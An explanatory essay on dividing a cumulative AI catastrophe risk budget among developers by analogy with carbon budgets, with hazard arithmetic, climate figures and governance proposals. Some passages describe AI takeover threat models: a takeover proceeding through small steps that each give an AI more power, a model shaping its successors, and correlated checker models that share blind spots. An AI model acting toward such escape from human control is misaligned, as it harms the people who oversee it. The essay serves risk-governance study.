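# Dividing a cumulative AI catastrophe risk budget the way carbon budgets are divided

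## What a carbon budget is, and what an AI risk budget would be

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that the world can still emit while keeping global warming below a stated limit. Climate scientists estimate the amount, and governments have argued for years over who may use it and how fast.

An AI risk budget would apply the same accounting to AI catastrophe, meaning here an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A government, or several together, would set the total probability of catastrophe it is willing to accept over some period. It would then divide that total among the months of the period and among the developers, meaning the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models. Nobody runs such a budget today. The comparison with carbon is attractive because climate policy has already been through most of the disputes that such a division would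 start, but it is also risky because a probability differs from a tonne of gas in ways that could make the division meaningless.

### Why CO2 has a total

A remaining carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit without exceeding a chosen temperature limit. Regulators can control soot by limiting how much chimneys release per day, because it washes out of the air within days or weeks, but CO2 accumulates. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026) restates the finding behind the budget, that long-term warming from CO2 is close to proportional to all the CO2 people have ever emitted. Its central estimate is about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A temperature limit therefore corresponds to a finite total, and subtracting past emissions gives the remaining budget. The budget counts net emissions, so removing a tonne of CO2 from the air makes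 room for another.

Because warming rises roughly in a straight line with cumulative emissions, it hardly matters when or where a tonne of CO2 is emitted. A tonne from a Texan power station in 2026 uses up as much of the budget as a tonne from an Indian steelworks in 2040. All countries therefore share one budget, and whatever one country uses is no longer available to the others.

Forster and colleagues estimate that the remaining carbon budget from the start of 2026 is 130 billion tonnes of CO2, for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 average. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, and at that rate the budget would last a little more than three years. A better chance of staying under the limit requires a smaller budget. For an 83% chance, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), a public web page that uses the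 same data, gives 30 billion tonnes, which is less than one year of emissions.

The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, publishes its own estimate each year. Its November 2026 report puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes from the start of 2027 for the same even chance, according to Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026), a Hungarian news article. This is 20 billion tonnes more than the earlier figure because the two groups make separate estimates, even though the world was on course to emit another 43.3 billion tonnes during 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), which covers the same study. For a limit of 2°C, the Global Carbon Project estimates 1,035 billion tonnes, or about 24 years of emissions at the present rate.

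A carbon budget has to be divided over time. The world could emit freely for three years and then stop abruptly, or cut emissions gradually over decades and stay within the same total. Dividing the budget among countries has been harder. Grandfathering gives each country a share in proportion to its current emissions, while equal per-capita sharing gives it a share in proportion to its population. China produces about a third of the world's fossil CO2 and has about a sixth of its people, so its share under grandfathering would be about twice its share under equal per-capita sharing. Other rules would subtract a country's past emissions or leave more room for poor countries.

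No treaty divides the carbon budget among countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government writes its own target and has to strengthen it every five years, but nothing makes the targets add up to the budget. Some jurisdictions have gone further. The European Union, for example, has run a cap-and-trade system since 2005. It issues a fixed number of permits, which companies buy and sell, and each company surrenders one permit for every tonne it emits.

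### A unit that adds up

A catastrophe budget needs a unit that can be added up the way tonnes can, and probabilities can't be. A commenter on *Risk Contracts*, a 2016 post on the web forum LessWrong, illustrated this with Russian roulette. If someone plays seven times with a six-chambered revolver, spinning the cylinder before each pull, adding the seven one-in-six risks gives 7/6, which is more than certainty. The player's chance of surviving all seven rounds is (5/6)^7, or 28%, so the chance of dying is 72%.

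The quantity that does add is hazard, a monthly rate that measures how likely a catastrophe is at a given moment if the world has avoided one until then. Hazard summed over time is cumulative hazard, written H, and it converts into a probability of catastrophe P by the formula

P = 1 − exp(−H)

where exp is the exponential function. Take a hazard of 1% a month and hold it for a year. Then H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. The answer falls a little short of 12% because the catastrophe can strike in, say, the ninth month only if the first eight passed without it. For small risks the gap hardly matters. Over longer stretches it does: the same 1% a month for five years gives an H of 0.60 and a probability of 45%, where simple addition would suggest 60%. The revolver comes out right as well. One pull carries a cumulative hazard of 0.182, seven pulls carry 1.28, and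 1.28 converts back to 72%.

The formula can also convert a limit on the probability of catastrophe into a cumulative hazard. A limit of 10% gives an H of 0.105, which can serve as the total. An AI risk budget is a fixed cumulative hazard that all developers together may incur over a stated period.

Suppose governments limit the risk of catastrophe to 10% over five years, and four developers, A, B, C and D, now cause 50, 30, 15 and 5% of the hazard. (The 10% keeps the arithmetic easy and isn't a judgement about what anyone ought to accept.) A 10% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.105. If the four together run a hazard of 1% a month, they use up this budget in ten and a half months, which is the same calculation as dividing a carbon budget of 130 billion tonnes by emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year. For the budget to last sixty months, their combined hazard has to average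 about 0.18% a month.

Research on provably safe AI gives one reason to want such a number. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a programme for building systems whose safety rests on a formal proof that they meet a written specification. A developer usually can't prove that a system acting in the open world will never cause harm, but might be able to show that the chance of harm over a given period stays below a bound, which somebody has to choose.

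The other reason is that several developers work at the same time. If A, B, C and D each proved that it would stay under 10% for the five years, each could claim to have met a 10% standard. But if each reached its limit and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe would be 34%. In units of hazard, each of the four would have used the whole 0.105, for a total of 0.42. A limit for the world therefore has to be divided into smaller limits for each developer, which requires a rule for dividing it.

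### Who has proposed one

No one seems to have worked out a scheme for dividing a cumulative AI risk budget among developers. The literature consists of a handful of web pages and opinion pieces, plus one risk-management paper with about a paragraph on the idea of a budget.

*Risk Contracts*, a post subtitled "A Crackpot Idea to Save the World", is the oldest of these. It describes people holding and trading rights to endanger the world, much as firms trade CO2 permits. In the comments, the author suggested giving every human alive in 2016 a risk allowance of 10^-15, or one in a million billion, which would divide a catastrophe budget equally per person. For the roughly 7.4 billion people alive that year, the allowances add up to about seven in a million, some 14,000 times smaller than the invented 10% limit.

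The first commenter in the thread objected that CO2 is easy to measure and has roughly linear effects, while neither is true of perceived risk. Every later version of the idea has to answer this objection. The author replied that nobody needs to know the exact risk, because a reliable upper bound is enough to tell an engineer how many safeguards to add, and that rocket designers choose back-up electronics this way. That works for components with known failure rates, but it is much more doubtful that anyone can put a trustworthy upper bound on the risk from a new AI model, and other commenters pressed this point.

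The fullest comparison with carbon is *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, a page on the Delegation Risk Framework website, which covers how far to trust AI systems with delegated work. The page pairs grandfathering, equal shares, permit trading and other climate instruments with AI counterparts. *About This Site* names Ozzie Gooen as the main author, with substantial help from the language model Claude. The site took a few days to write and warns that some numbers and citations may be inaccurate, so the page is best used as a list of options.

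Its unit is also expected damage in dollars rather than hazard. In the site's *Delegation Risk Calculator*, the user multiplies the probability of each failure by the damage in dollars and adds up the results. That suits a firm deciding how much of its bookkeeping to hand to an AI system. It suits a permanent loss of control badly, because that has no market price and because the same total can come from many small mishaps or from a slight chance of ruin. In *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, Gooen favours three models other than carbon budgets: the way banks split portfolio risk, the safety targets of nuclear and aerospace engineering, and mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that make honest reporting in people's interest.

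*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) is a third proposal that starts from carbon. Writing on the World Economic Forum's website in a personal capacity, Christoph proposed a cap on the computing power used in high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits that independent evaluations would weight for risk. Computing power has some of the advantages of CO2 because inspectors can count it, and cloud providers already meter it and bill for it. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". His cap would limit one contributor to the risk, but the probability of catastrophe could still rise if developers learned to get more dangerous capabilities from the same computing power.

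*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written at the organisation SaferAI, uses the word "budget" without mentioning carbon. It starts from a risk tolerance, the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI systems. It suggests that once this tolerance is a number, a developer can treat it as a budget and divide it among different capabilities. A company that wants better coding models, which also make cyberattacks easier, might set aside more of its budget for cyber misuse and leave less for everything else. Experts would advise on the split, weighing the benefits of each capability.

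The developer then turns each portion into a pair of thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for the protection that must be in place by then. In the paper's hypothetical example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must have a specified level of information security to keep the yearly risk of large economic damage below 1%. If the developer cannot reach the required protection, it has to stop development until it can. Campos and colleagues admit that it is still difficult to tie a test score to a probability of harm.

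This differs from a shared cumulative budget in two ways. First, Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance, but without regulation they ask each developer to set its own, and they give no rule for splitting society's tolerance among several companies. Each company could use all of it, as in the 34% case above. Second, their tolerances are annual. One example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit resets each year, so five years at 10% give a 41% chance of such damage.

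The most recent proposal has the same feature but covers a shorter period. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that the US government could require each company to incur less than 1% existential risk per month, as estimated by outside assessors with employee-level access. The paper offers the 1% as an example and derives it from an illustrative total, which is a budget of sorts. It came out a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for tools to slow the development of automated AI research.

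The rule, however, is a risk ceiling, which caps hazard per month but not the total. Three companies that each ran at the 1% limit for a year would together accumulate an H of 0.36, a 30% chance of catastrophe, without any of them breaking the rule. A fourth company doing the same would raise the chance to 38%.

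## Checking whether catastrophe risk adds up the way emissions do

A carbon budget is workable because tonnes of CO2 add up, it doesn't matter who emits them, each tonne keeps warming the planet long after it is emitted, and the order of emissions hardly matters. Governments can divide a total of AI hazard in the same way only if hazard behaves roughly as CO2 does. Hazard adds up as well as tonnes do, but it differs in the other three respects, and each difference changes what a budget can guarantee.

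### Adding up

Probabilities don't add because chances of survival multiply, as they did over the seven pulls of the revolver. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and cumulative hazard is a logarithm. Turning the earlier formula round gives

H = −ln(1 − P)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 1 − P is the chance of survival. Once an accountant has converted each risk this way, the results add up, however many there are.

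The LessWrong commenter who brought up Russian roulette objected that the seven risks add up to more than one and, more seriously, that subtracting probabilities from a budget makes the amount used depend on how the player describes the game. Seven separate pulls use 7/6 of a budget of 1, but a single game of seven pulls uses only 72% of it, so a player could use less of the budget by relabelling the pulls as one game. Measuring risk as hazard prevents this, because the total is 1.28 either way.

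Measuring risk in units of hazard removes a second oddity. Subtracting each pull's probability from a budget of 1 would allow six pulls and forbid the seventh, although the seventh is no more dangerous than the first. In units of hazard, a 100% limit corresponds to an infinite budget. A 50% limit corresponds to 0.693, which is enough for three pulls (a 42% chance of death) but not four (52%).

The original proposer replied that the gap is negligible for small probabilities. That is true of allowances of 10^-15 and nearly true of the invented 10% limit, where the cumulative hazard of 0.105 is only about 5% larger than the probability. But the gap is large for the AI risks that some forecasters discuss. In its worked example, AI Futures Project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts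 at almost everything. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI, converts this to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Adding the probabilities for two such periods would give an impossible 150%, while adding their hazards gives 2.77, which corresponds to a probability of 94%.

The same arithmetic covers any length of time. *what is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces an example from *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. In it, the risk of extinction is 1% in one century and falls by a tenth each century after that, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. Multiplying the survival chances for all those centuries gives a 90.46% chance of surviving indefinitely. The hazards add up to just over 0.100, so a finite budget can cover an endless future if the risk shrinks fast enough. At a steady 1% a century, the total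 would eventually exceed any budget.

Some proposals add risks directly. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for tracking the risk of an AI system while it runs, sets the system's total budget as the sum of the maximum risks allowed for its datasets, hardware and models. If these are probabilities, the sum overstates the danger. Three components at 10% each add up to 30%, but the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 27% if they are independent. Adding probabilities this way never understates the chance that at least one component goes wrong.

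### When several developers could fail

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, because the sum double-counts cases in which two happen together. This holds however the events are connected, so it is useful when nobody knows how one developer's failure relates to another's.

If A, B, C and D get shares of 5%, 3%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the invented 10% limit, the chance of catastrophe depends on how their failures overlap. If no two of them could fail in the same five years, it would be the full 10%. If their failures were unrelated, it would be 9.7%. If their failures overlapped completely, so that A failed whenever any of the others did, it would be A's 5%. In that case governments could double every share and still keep the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Shares that add up to the limit therefore keep the total risk within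 it, but in this example they could leave as much as half of it unused.

Shares written as hazard add up to slightly more than the 10% limit when converted to probabilities. Half of 0.105, for example, converts to 5.13%, and the four converted shares add up to 10.3%. If the developers' failures never overlapped, the total risk could therefore exceed the limit by about a third of a percentage point. Governments that want a strict guarantee can instead write the shares as probabilities that add up to 10%.

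Two countries' tonnes of CO2 never overlap, but AI failures probably would, judging by how today's language models make mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

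Other researchers have found the same pattern in tasks closer to real decisions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, had seven language models respond to 64 simulated trading situations and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainder was more similar between more capable models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, though with only 21 pairs of models to compare, this is weak evidence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

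The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that models which look independent may share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. But quiz answers, simulated trades and forecasts are very different from a loss of control. They make overlap between developers plausible but don't show how large it is, so a government that handed out shares totaling more than 10% would be relying on an estimate of the overlap that nobody has.

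Overlap also makes some risks worse. The sum applies where any one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Many safety plans instead rely on several safeguards that would all have to fail, such as three models checking the work of a fourth. If each checker misses one dangerous act in ten and their misses are unrelated, one act in a thousand gets through, but if they all miss the same acts, one in ten does. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about designs that assume separate components fail under different conditions, and cautions that counting providers may overstate how different the models are.

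This matters for the budget because an independent assessor has to estimate how much of it each developer uses. If the assessor treated A's three checkers as unrelated when they share a blind spot, it would put the danger at a hundredth of its true size. The four shares would add up to 10% on paper, but the real total could be far higher.

One developer can also raise another's hazard, whereas a new power station in Texas doesn't make an Indian steelworks emit more CO2. AI Futures Project notes that competitors can steal a leading company's model or distil it, which means training their own model on its outputs, and that assessments of near-term risk struggle to account for such side effects. If A's new model lets D build something that D can't control, an assessor looking only inside D would count all of the extra hazard against D's share of the budget. The total would still be right, but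 if the copy went to a company outside the scheme, the extra hazard wouldn't count against anyone's share.

### What a survived risk leaves behind

CO2 from a car journey in 2026 will still be warming the planet after the car is scrapped, but a month of AI risk that ends without a catastrophe may have no lasting effect. The LessWrong commenter concluded from this that a risk budget refills. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday takes on perhaps one chance in ten million of dying. Once they are safely home, their future odds are the same as before the trip. On this view, people should weigh each risk against its benefit when it comes up, and should not be more cautious because of risks they have already survived.

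The proposal's author disagreed. He held that each act reduces the budget by its estimated risk, whatever happens afterwards, because the act destroys a fraction of the possible futures. Ord takes a similar view of humanity as a whole. *what is existential security* quotes him calling for "a strict risk budget over our entire future" and describing it as a "non-renewable resource" for the generations to share.

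The disagreement is about the date from which risk is measured. Suppose the four developers use the invented budget evenly and reach month 30 without a catastrophe. They have used 0.053 of the 0.105, and if they keep to the rest, the chance of catastrophe in the remaining thirty months is 5.1%. If governments instead declare the budget full again, the developers may run a 10% chance over those thirty months. At month 30, this looks no worse than the risk governments accepted at the start. But measured from the start, the chance over the five years has risen to 14.6%. If governments refilled the budget every thirty months for ten years and the developers used all of it each time, the chance would reach 34%.

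A promised limit on total risk therefore has to cover every gamble, including those that turn out well, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will. Anyone who plans to refill the budget after each period without a catastrophe has chosen a higher limit from the start and ought to say so.

The commenter's argument still has force at month 30, because having taken a risk isn't in itself a reason to take less later. If governments chose 10% by weighing the danger against the benefits, and both look the same halfway through, the same weighing would support another 0.105. Governments can't reset a carbon budget this way, because a vote doesn't remove CO2 already in the air. A parliament can vote to refill an AI risk budget, so the budget limits risk only as long as governments keep to it.

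Survival provides some evidence about how dangerous the activity was. Suppose assessors think it equally likely that the hazard is 0.1% a month or 3% a month. After a year without a catastrophe, the probability of the lower figure rises from 50% to 59%. That is a reason to deduct slightly less from the risk budget for later months. The adjustment is small because even at 3% a month, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is about 70%.

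The cinema example also assumes that the driver knows she has arrived home. A loss of control might be harder to notice. AI Futures Project points out that an AI takeover would probably involve many steps, each giving the AI a little more power, so it is hard to say which step makes it irreversible. An obvious sign, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the ability to intervene. A model trained in month 10 could also influence how its successors are built and lead to a catastrophe in month 40. In that case, the risk taken in month 10 would remain in month 11, even if nothing had visibly gone wrong.

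Models that stay in use are the clearest exception to the idea that a risk is over once it has been survived. Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step hazard and state hazard. Step hazard comes with each advance in capability, and its size depends on how far the developer goes. State hazard comes with each month that a model of a given capability is in the world. A developer that pauses its research stops adding step hazard, but state hazard continues for as long as people use its existing models.

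A developer can end the state hazard of a model on its own servers by switching the model off, but it can't do this once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or someone has stolen them. Suppose D publishes a model at the start of the five years that carries a state hazard of 0.05% a month. Over sixty months this uses 0.03 of the budget, which is more than a quarter of everyone's total and about six times D's own share of 0.005. If D had kept the weights private and withdrawn the model after a year, it would have used 0.006. Publishing weights therefore resembles emitting CO2 more closely than anything else a developer does, since one decision adds risk in every later month.

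### Whether the order matters

A temperature limit can be converted into a limit on total CO2 emissions because warming depends very little on when the CO2 is emitted. Forster and colleagues do this for 1.5°C. Human activity had warmed the world by an average of 1.24°C over 2016–2025, and they expect changes in other gases and in particles to add 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for CO2. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that is about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade. Subtracting the 213 billion tonnes emitted between then and the end of 2025, and another 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost, leaves roughly the published budget of 130 billion tonnes.

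This relationship has limits. Depending on how far people cut methane and other non-CO2 emissions, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more than the entire remaining budget. Past CO2 may also cause some warming that hasn't appeared yet. For small overshoots, removing a tonne of CO2 probably cancels out emitting one, but some model studies find that this holds less well for large overshoots.

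The published figure also depends on method. In the 2018 Scientific American article *How the “Carbon Budget” Is Causing Problems*, the climate researcher Glen Peters said that scientists had oversold the budget and that people had come to treat it as a single number, "almost like a property of the climate system". A 2017 study had put the amount left for 1.5°C at about 700 billion tonnes, while some earlier estimates gave 200 to 400 billion. These disputes are about the size of the total. Whichever estimate governments choose, a tonne emitted in any year uses up about the same amount of it.

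How much of the budget an advance in AI capability uses depends on how much safety research comes before it. In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard of every later AI model by exp(−S), so each 0.69 added to S halves the hazard. Suppose an advance would use 0.04 of the budget today. If developers first do enough safety research to halve the hazard, the advance uses 0.02. If they do the same research afterward, it uses 0.04. Waiting also uses some of the budget, because the models already in use go on adding state hazard. Whether delay reduces total risk depends on how much a month of research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured.

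The order of events affects how much hazard an advance creates, but the hazards still add up to the same total whenever they occur. A hazard of 0.02 in the first year and 0.04 in the fourth gives the same probability of catastrophe as the reverse. Similarly, a unit of electricity causes less CO2 in a country that has already built wind farms, but the tonnes still add up. However, assessors can only estimate the hazard from a new model, whereas engineers can measure the CO2 from a power station.

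Governments should be careful about dividing a stand-in for hazard, such as computing power. A training run could cause twice as much hazard before a breakthrough in safety research as after it, yet use the same amount of a developer's computing share. A share of hazard would mean the same thing throughout the five years. Developers would also use less of their shares when other developers' safety research made their models safer. If D published a method that halved the hazard of everyone's models, A would save ten times as much of the budget as D, because A causes ten times as much hazard.

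### One event, and two kinds of chance

Emitting 10 billion tonnes more than the carbon budget allows adds about 0.0045°C of warming and slightly more damage. Exceeding an AI risk budget also raises the probability of catastrophe gradually. For example, using 0.116 instead of 0.105 raises it from 10% to about 11%. But a catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether developers kept to the budget. Developers that used the whole budget would still have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while developers that used five times as much would have a 59% chance of getting through the five years without one.

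The percentages attached to the two budgets also mean different things. The 130 billion tonnes for 1.5°C come with a 50% likelihood, and Forster and colleagues explain that this covers only uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to CO2 in the near term. The climate has one response, which scientists don't know exactly, and 130 billion tonnes will take the world past 1.5°C if it is stronger than their central estimate. The same response applies every year, so emissions in 2027 and 2028 aren't separate gambles.

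In Russian roulette, the player knows the odds exactly, and chance decides each pull independently. AI risk involves both chance and uncertainty about the odds, and the proportions affect whether a risk budget can be divided at all.

Suppose the danger is entirely of the climate kind. There is a 10% chance that current methods can't control the next generation of AI, in which case the first developer to build it will lose control, and a 90% chance that the methods work for everyone. The first developer takes the whole 10% risk. If it succeeds and the others can see that it has, they add no risk by following with the same methods. Dividing the 10% into four shares would make no sense here, because A can't use its 5% share to make half an attempt. If the danger were instead like roulette, each developer's attempt would add its own risk, and four attempts at 10% each would give the 34% from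 the earlier example.

Most estimates of AI risk mix the two. AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain how hard it will be to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, so its 75% presumably contains a good deal of the climate kind. When the hazard itself is uncertain, converting its average to a probability overstates the risk. Suppose assessors think the cumulative hazard over some period is either 0 or 2.77, with equal chances. The average is 1.386, which the formula converts to 75%. But the chance of catastrophe is 47%, half of the 94% that would apply if the higher figure were correct. The difference almost disappears for small totals. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 0.21, the average of 0.105 converts to 10%, and the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. A budget written in average hazard is therefore always at least as strict as the limit it came from, and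 it becomes stricter the more the assessors disagree about the danger.

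## Setting the total

The carbon budget of 130 billion tonnes is calculated with a short formula, and all but one of its inputs are estimates that scientists revise every year. The formula for an AI risk budget is even shorter and has a single input, which has to be chosen rather than estimated.

### The carbon formula

Forster and colleagues use the method of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In outline it is

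budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − expected non-CO2 warming) ÷ warming per tonne − correction for feedbacks

with one more subtraction for what people have emitted since the date to which "warming so far" refers. With the inputs for 1.5°C given earlier, 0.16°C of room for CO2 becomes roughly 130 billion tonnes.

Governments choose the temperature limit, and a small change in it can greatly change the carbon budget. The Paris Agreement names two limits, "well below" 2°C and, as an aspiration, 1.5°C. Portfolio reports Global Carbon Project estimates in which raising the limit from 1.5°C to 1.7°C increases the budget from 150 to 510 billion tonnes.

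Scientists estimate the other inputs. One is warming so far, which counts only the part that people caused, averaged over ten years so that one hot El Niño year doesn't use up the budget. Forster and colleagues put it at 1.24°C, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. Each hundredth of a degree corresponds to about 22 billion tonnes of CO2, or half a year of emissions, so even a small correction to this input changes the remaining budget substantially.

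The 0.10°C for other pollutants is partly a forecast of policy, based on the world cutting methane by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four-fifths between 2020 and 2050. Cutting sulphur dioxide adds warming, because sulphur particles reflect sunlight. If the cuts in methane and nitrous oxide don't happen, the remaining CO2 budget shrinks even if no extra CO2 is emitted.

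The correction for feedbacks is small, at 7 billion tonnes. The central calculation sets delayed warming from past emissions to zero, and Forster and colleagues separately test how uncertainty in that value affects the result.

### How firm the 130 is

The carbon budget is 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of keeping to the limit and 30 billion for an 83% chance. The two figures differ only because they are based on different values for the warming per tonne. By the formula, the smaller budget corresponds to about 0.64°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, instead of 0.45°C. Being fairly sure of keeping to the limit means planning for a climate that responds more strongly than scientists expect, which cuts the budget by more than three-quarters.

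Even the 83% is generous, because it covers no other source of uncertainty. When Forster and colleagues add uncertainty about delayed warming, other pollutants and feedbacks, some budgets for low warming limits at high likelihoods become negative. A negative budget means the world has already emitted too much CO2 and would have to remove some from the air to get back under the limit.

The total also changes from year to year for reasons other than emissions. *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years* reports a central estimate for 1.5°C of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025. The world emitted 42 billion tonnes that year, which corresponds to just under 0.02°C by the formula, but the next estimate was also 130 billion. According to Climate Change Tracker, human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected, which offset most of the year's emissions.

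Over a longer period, revisions have mostly lowered the budget. It has shrunk by about 370 billion tonnes since 2020, the starting point for the IPCC's last assessment. People emitted about 250 billion of that. The remaining third came from better models of how much cooling the world loses as it cleans up its air, and from more warming than expected. The two main groups still disagree. According to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), the Global Carbon Project's 2025 report gave 170 billion tonnes for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. That is 40 billion more than Forster and colleagues found.

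Earlier disputes of this kind led Glen Peters to complain in 2018 that scientists had oversold a single number. The climate policy researcher Oliver Geden worried that governments would take the budget as proof that they still had time to delay. For many, he told E&E News in an article reprinted by Scientific American, "it seems always to be five minutes to midnight". When the 2017 study raised the estimated budget for 1.5°C, the Daily Mail reported that fears of warming were exaggerated. Peters and Geden both preferred that countries commit to a date for reaching net zero emissions, which doesn't change when the budget is revised.

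### Event, probability and period

For AI, someone has to decide which catastrophe the budget covers, its maximum acceptable probability, and the period over which that probability applies. A one-line calculation then converts the probability to hazard.

The event is harder to define than a temperature. A threshold of a billion deaths might be crossed too late for governments to act, so AI Futures Project prefers earlier ones, such as the point at which a company's chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or the US government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies. The group concedes that these thresholds are vague and may be harder to agree on.

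The total depends on which outcome the limit covers. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all losses of control would end in a billion deaths. A 10% limit on the chance of a billion deaths then permits a 20% chance of losing control. That is a cumulative hazard of 0.223, more than double the 0.105 allowed by a 10% limit on loss of control. AI Futures Project would ideally regulate several thresholds, from catastrophe up to extinction. Each would need its own budget, and a developer would have to stay within all of them.

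Whoever sets the total must also decide which causes count. The carbon formula subtracts the warming expected from methane before converting the rest into a CO2 budget. Similarly, a government that promised a 10% limit on the risk of loss of control from any source would first subtract the hazard that the four developers can no longer influence. If D had already published the model from the earlier example, which adds 0.03 over five years, only 0.075 would remain to divide. With enough such published models, the remainder would be negative, as some carbon budgets are.

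The table shows how the result depends on the probability and the period. The last two columns give the average monthly hazard allowed for all developers combined.

| Limit on the chance of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard | Monthly hazard if the period is 18 months | Monthly hazard if the period is five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.006% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.59% | 0.18% |
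| 40% | 0.511 | 2.8% | 0.85% |

A carbon budget has no end date, because it covers all future CO2 emissions. The nearest equivalent would be an AI risk budget with no end date, but that would require governments to eventually reduce the annual risk almost to zero, and nobody knows when or whether that will be possible. A budget for a short period avoids this problem by leaving later years unregulated.

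Other industries offer examples of how to pick the probability. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that government agencies usually define the acceptable risk while companies have to prove they meet it. The US nuclear regulator requires operators to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core stays below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large release of radioactivity below one in a million. The British regulator relies less on numbers and asks operators to keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. AI companies, by contrast, mostly set their own limits.

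### Where the 1% a month comes from

AI Futures Project is the only group to have published a worked total. It starts from the 75% chance of takeover at full speed and assumes that going from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts would then take a year and a half. If the US government required independent assessors to approve each company's risk, the chance might fall to about 40%. Assuming three frontier companies, the group arrives at roughly 1% per company per month.

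The arithmetic is correct. A 40% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Three companies over eighteen months make 54 company-months, and 0.511 ÷ 54 is 0.0095, or just under 1% a month per company. Without regulation, the cumulative hazard would be 1.386, or about 2.6% a month per company, so the rule would require each company to cut its monthly hazard by almost two-thirds.

The eighteen months is the weak input, because it assumes companies work at full speed and the rule is meant to slow them down. Elsewhere in the proposal, the group estimates that the United States could delay by about a year before China caught up. If that delay stretched the eighteen months to thirty, three companies would accumulate 90 company-months, and keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of 0.57% a month. If the limit stayed at 1%, the total would grow with the delay. More companies would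 also require a lower limit. With the four developers in the invented example and the original eighteen months, each could have 0.71% a month.

AI Futures Project's 40% total is the lowest risk that it thinks the United States could reach alone while staying ahead of China. It suggests relaxing the limit if China speeds up and tightening it if China regulates too. Climate policy would look similar if governments decided how fast they were willing to cut emissions and then announced whatever temperature followed. This approach makes some sense, since a limit that no company can meet amounts to a ban, and the US government can't enforce a ban in China. But the total reflects what is feasible under competition. AI Futures Project did not ask what risk people would accept, so quoting 40% as an acceptable level misreads it.

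AI Futures Project calls its own figure of 1% a month "enormously high" for an outcome much worse than a plane crash. It compares the figure with the US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that a catastrophic aircraft failure be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is about 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, some 14,000 times the aviation limit. Over a year, it would be about 1,200 times the US limit for reactor core damage. The group nevertheless doubts that companies could easily get the risk down even to 1% a month, because AI would be changing so fast.

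### What a lower risk is worth

Cost-benefit analysis instead starts with how much people would give up to reduce the risk. The economist Charles Jones works this out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. On that valuation, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a risk of death of about 0.3%.

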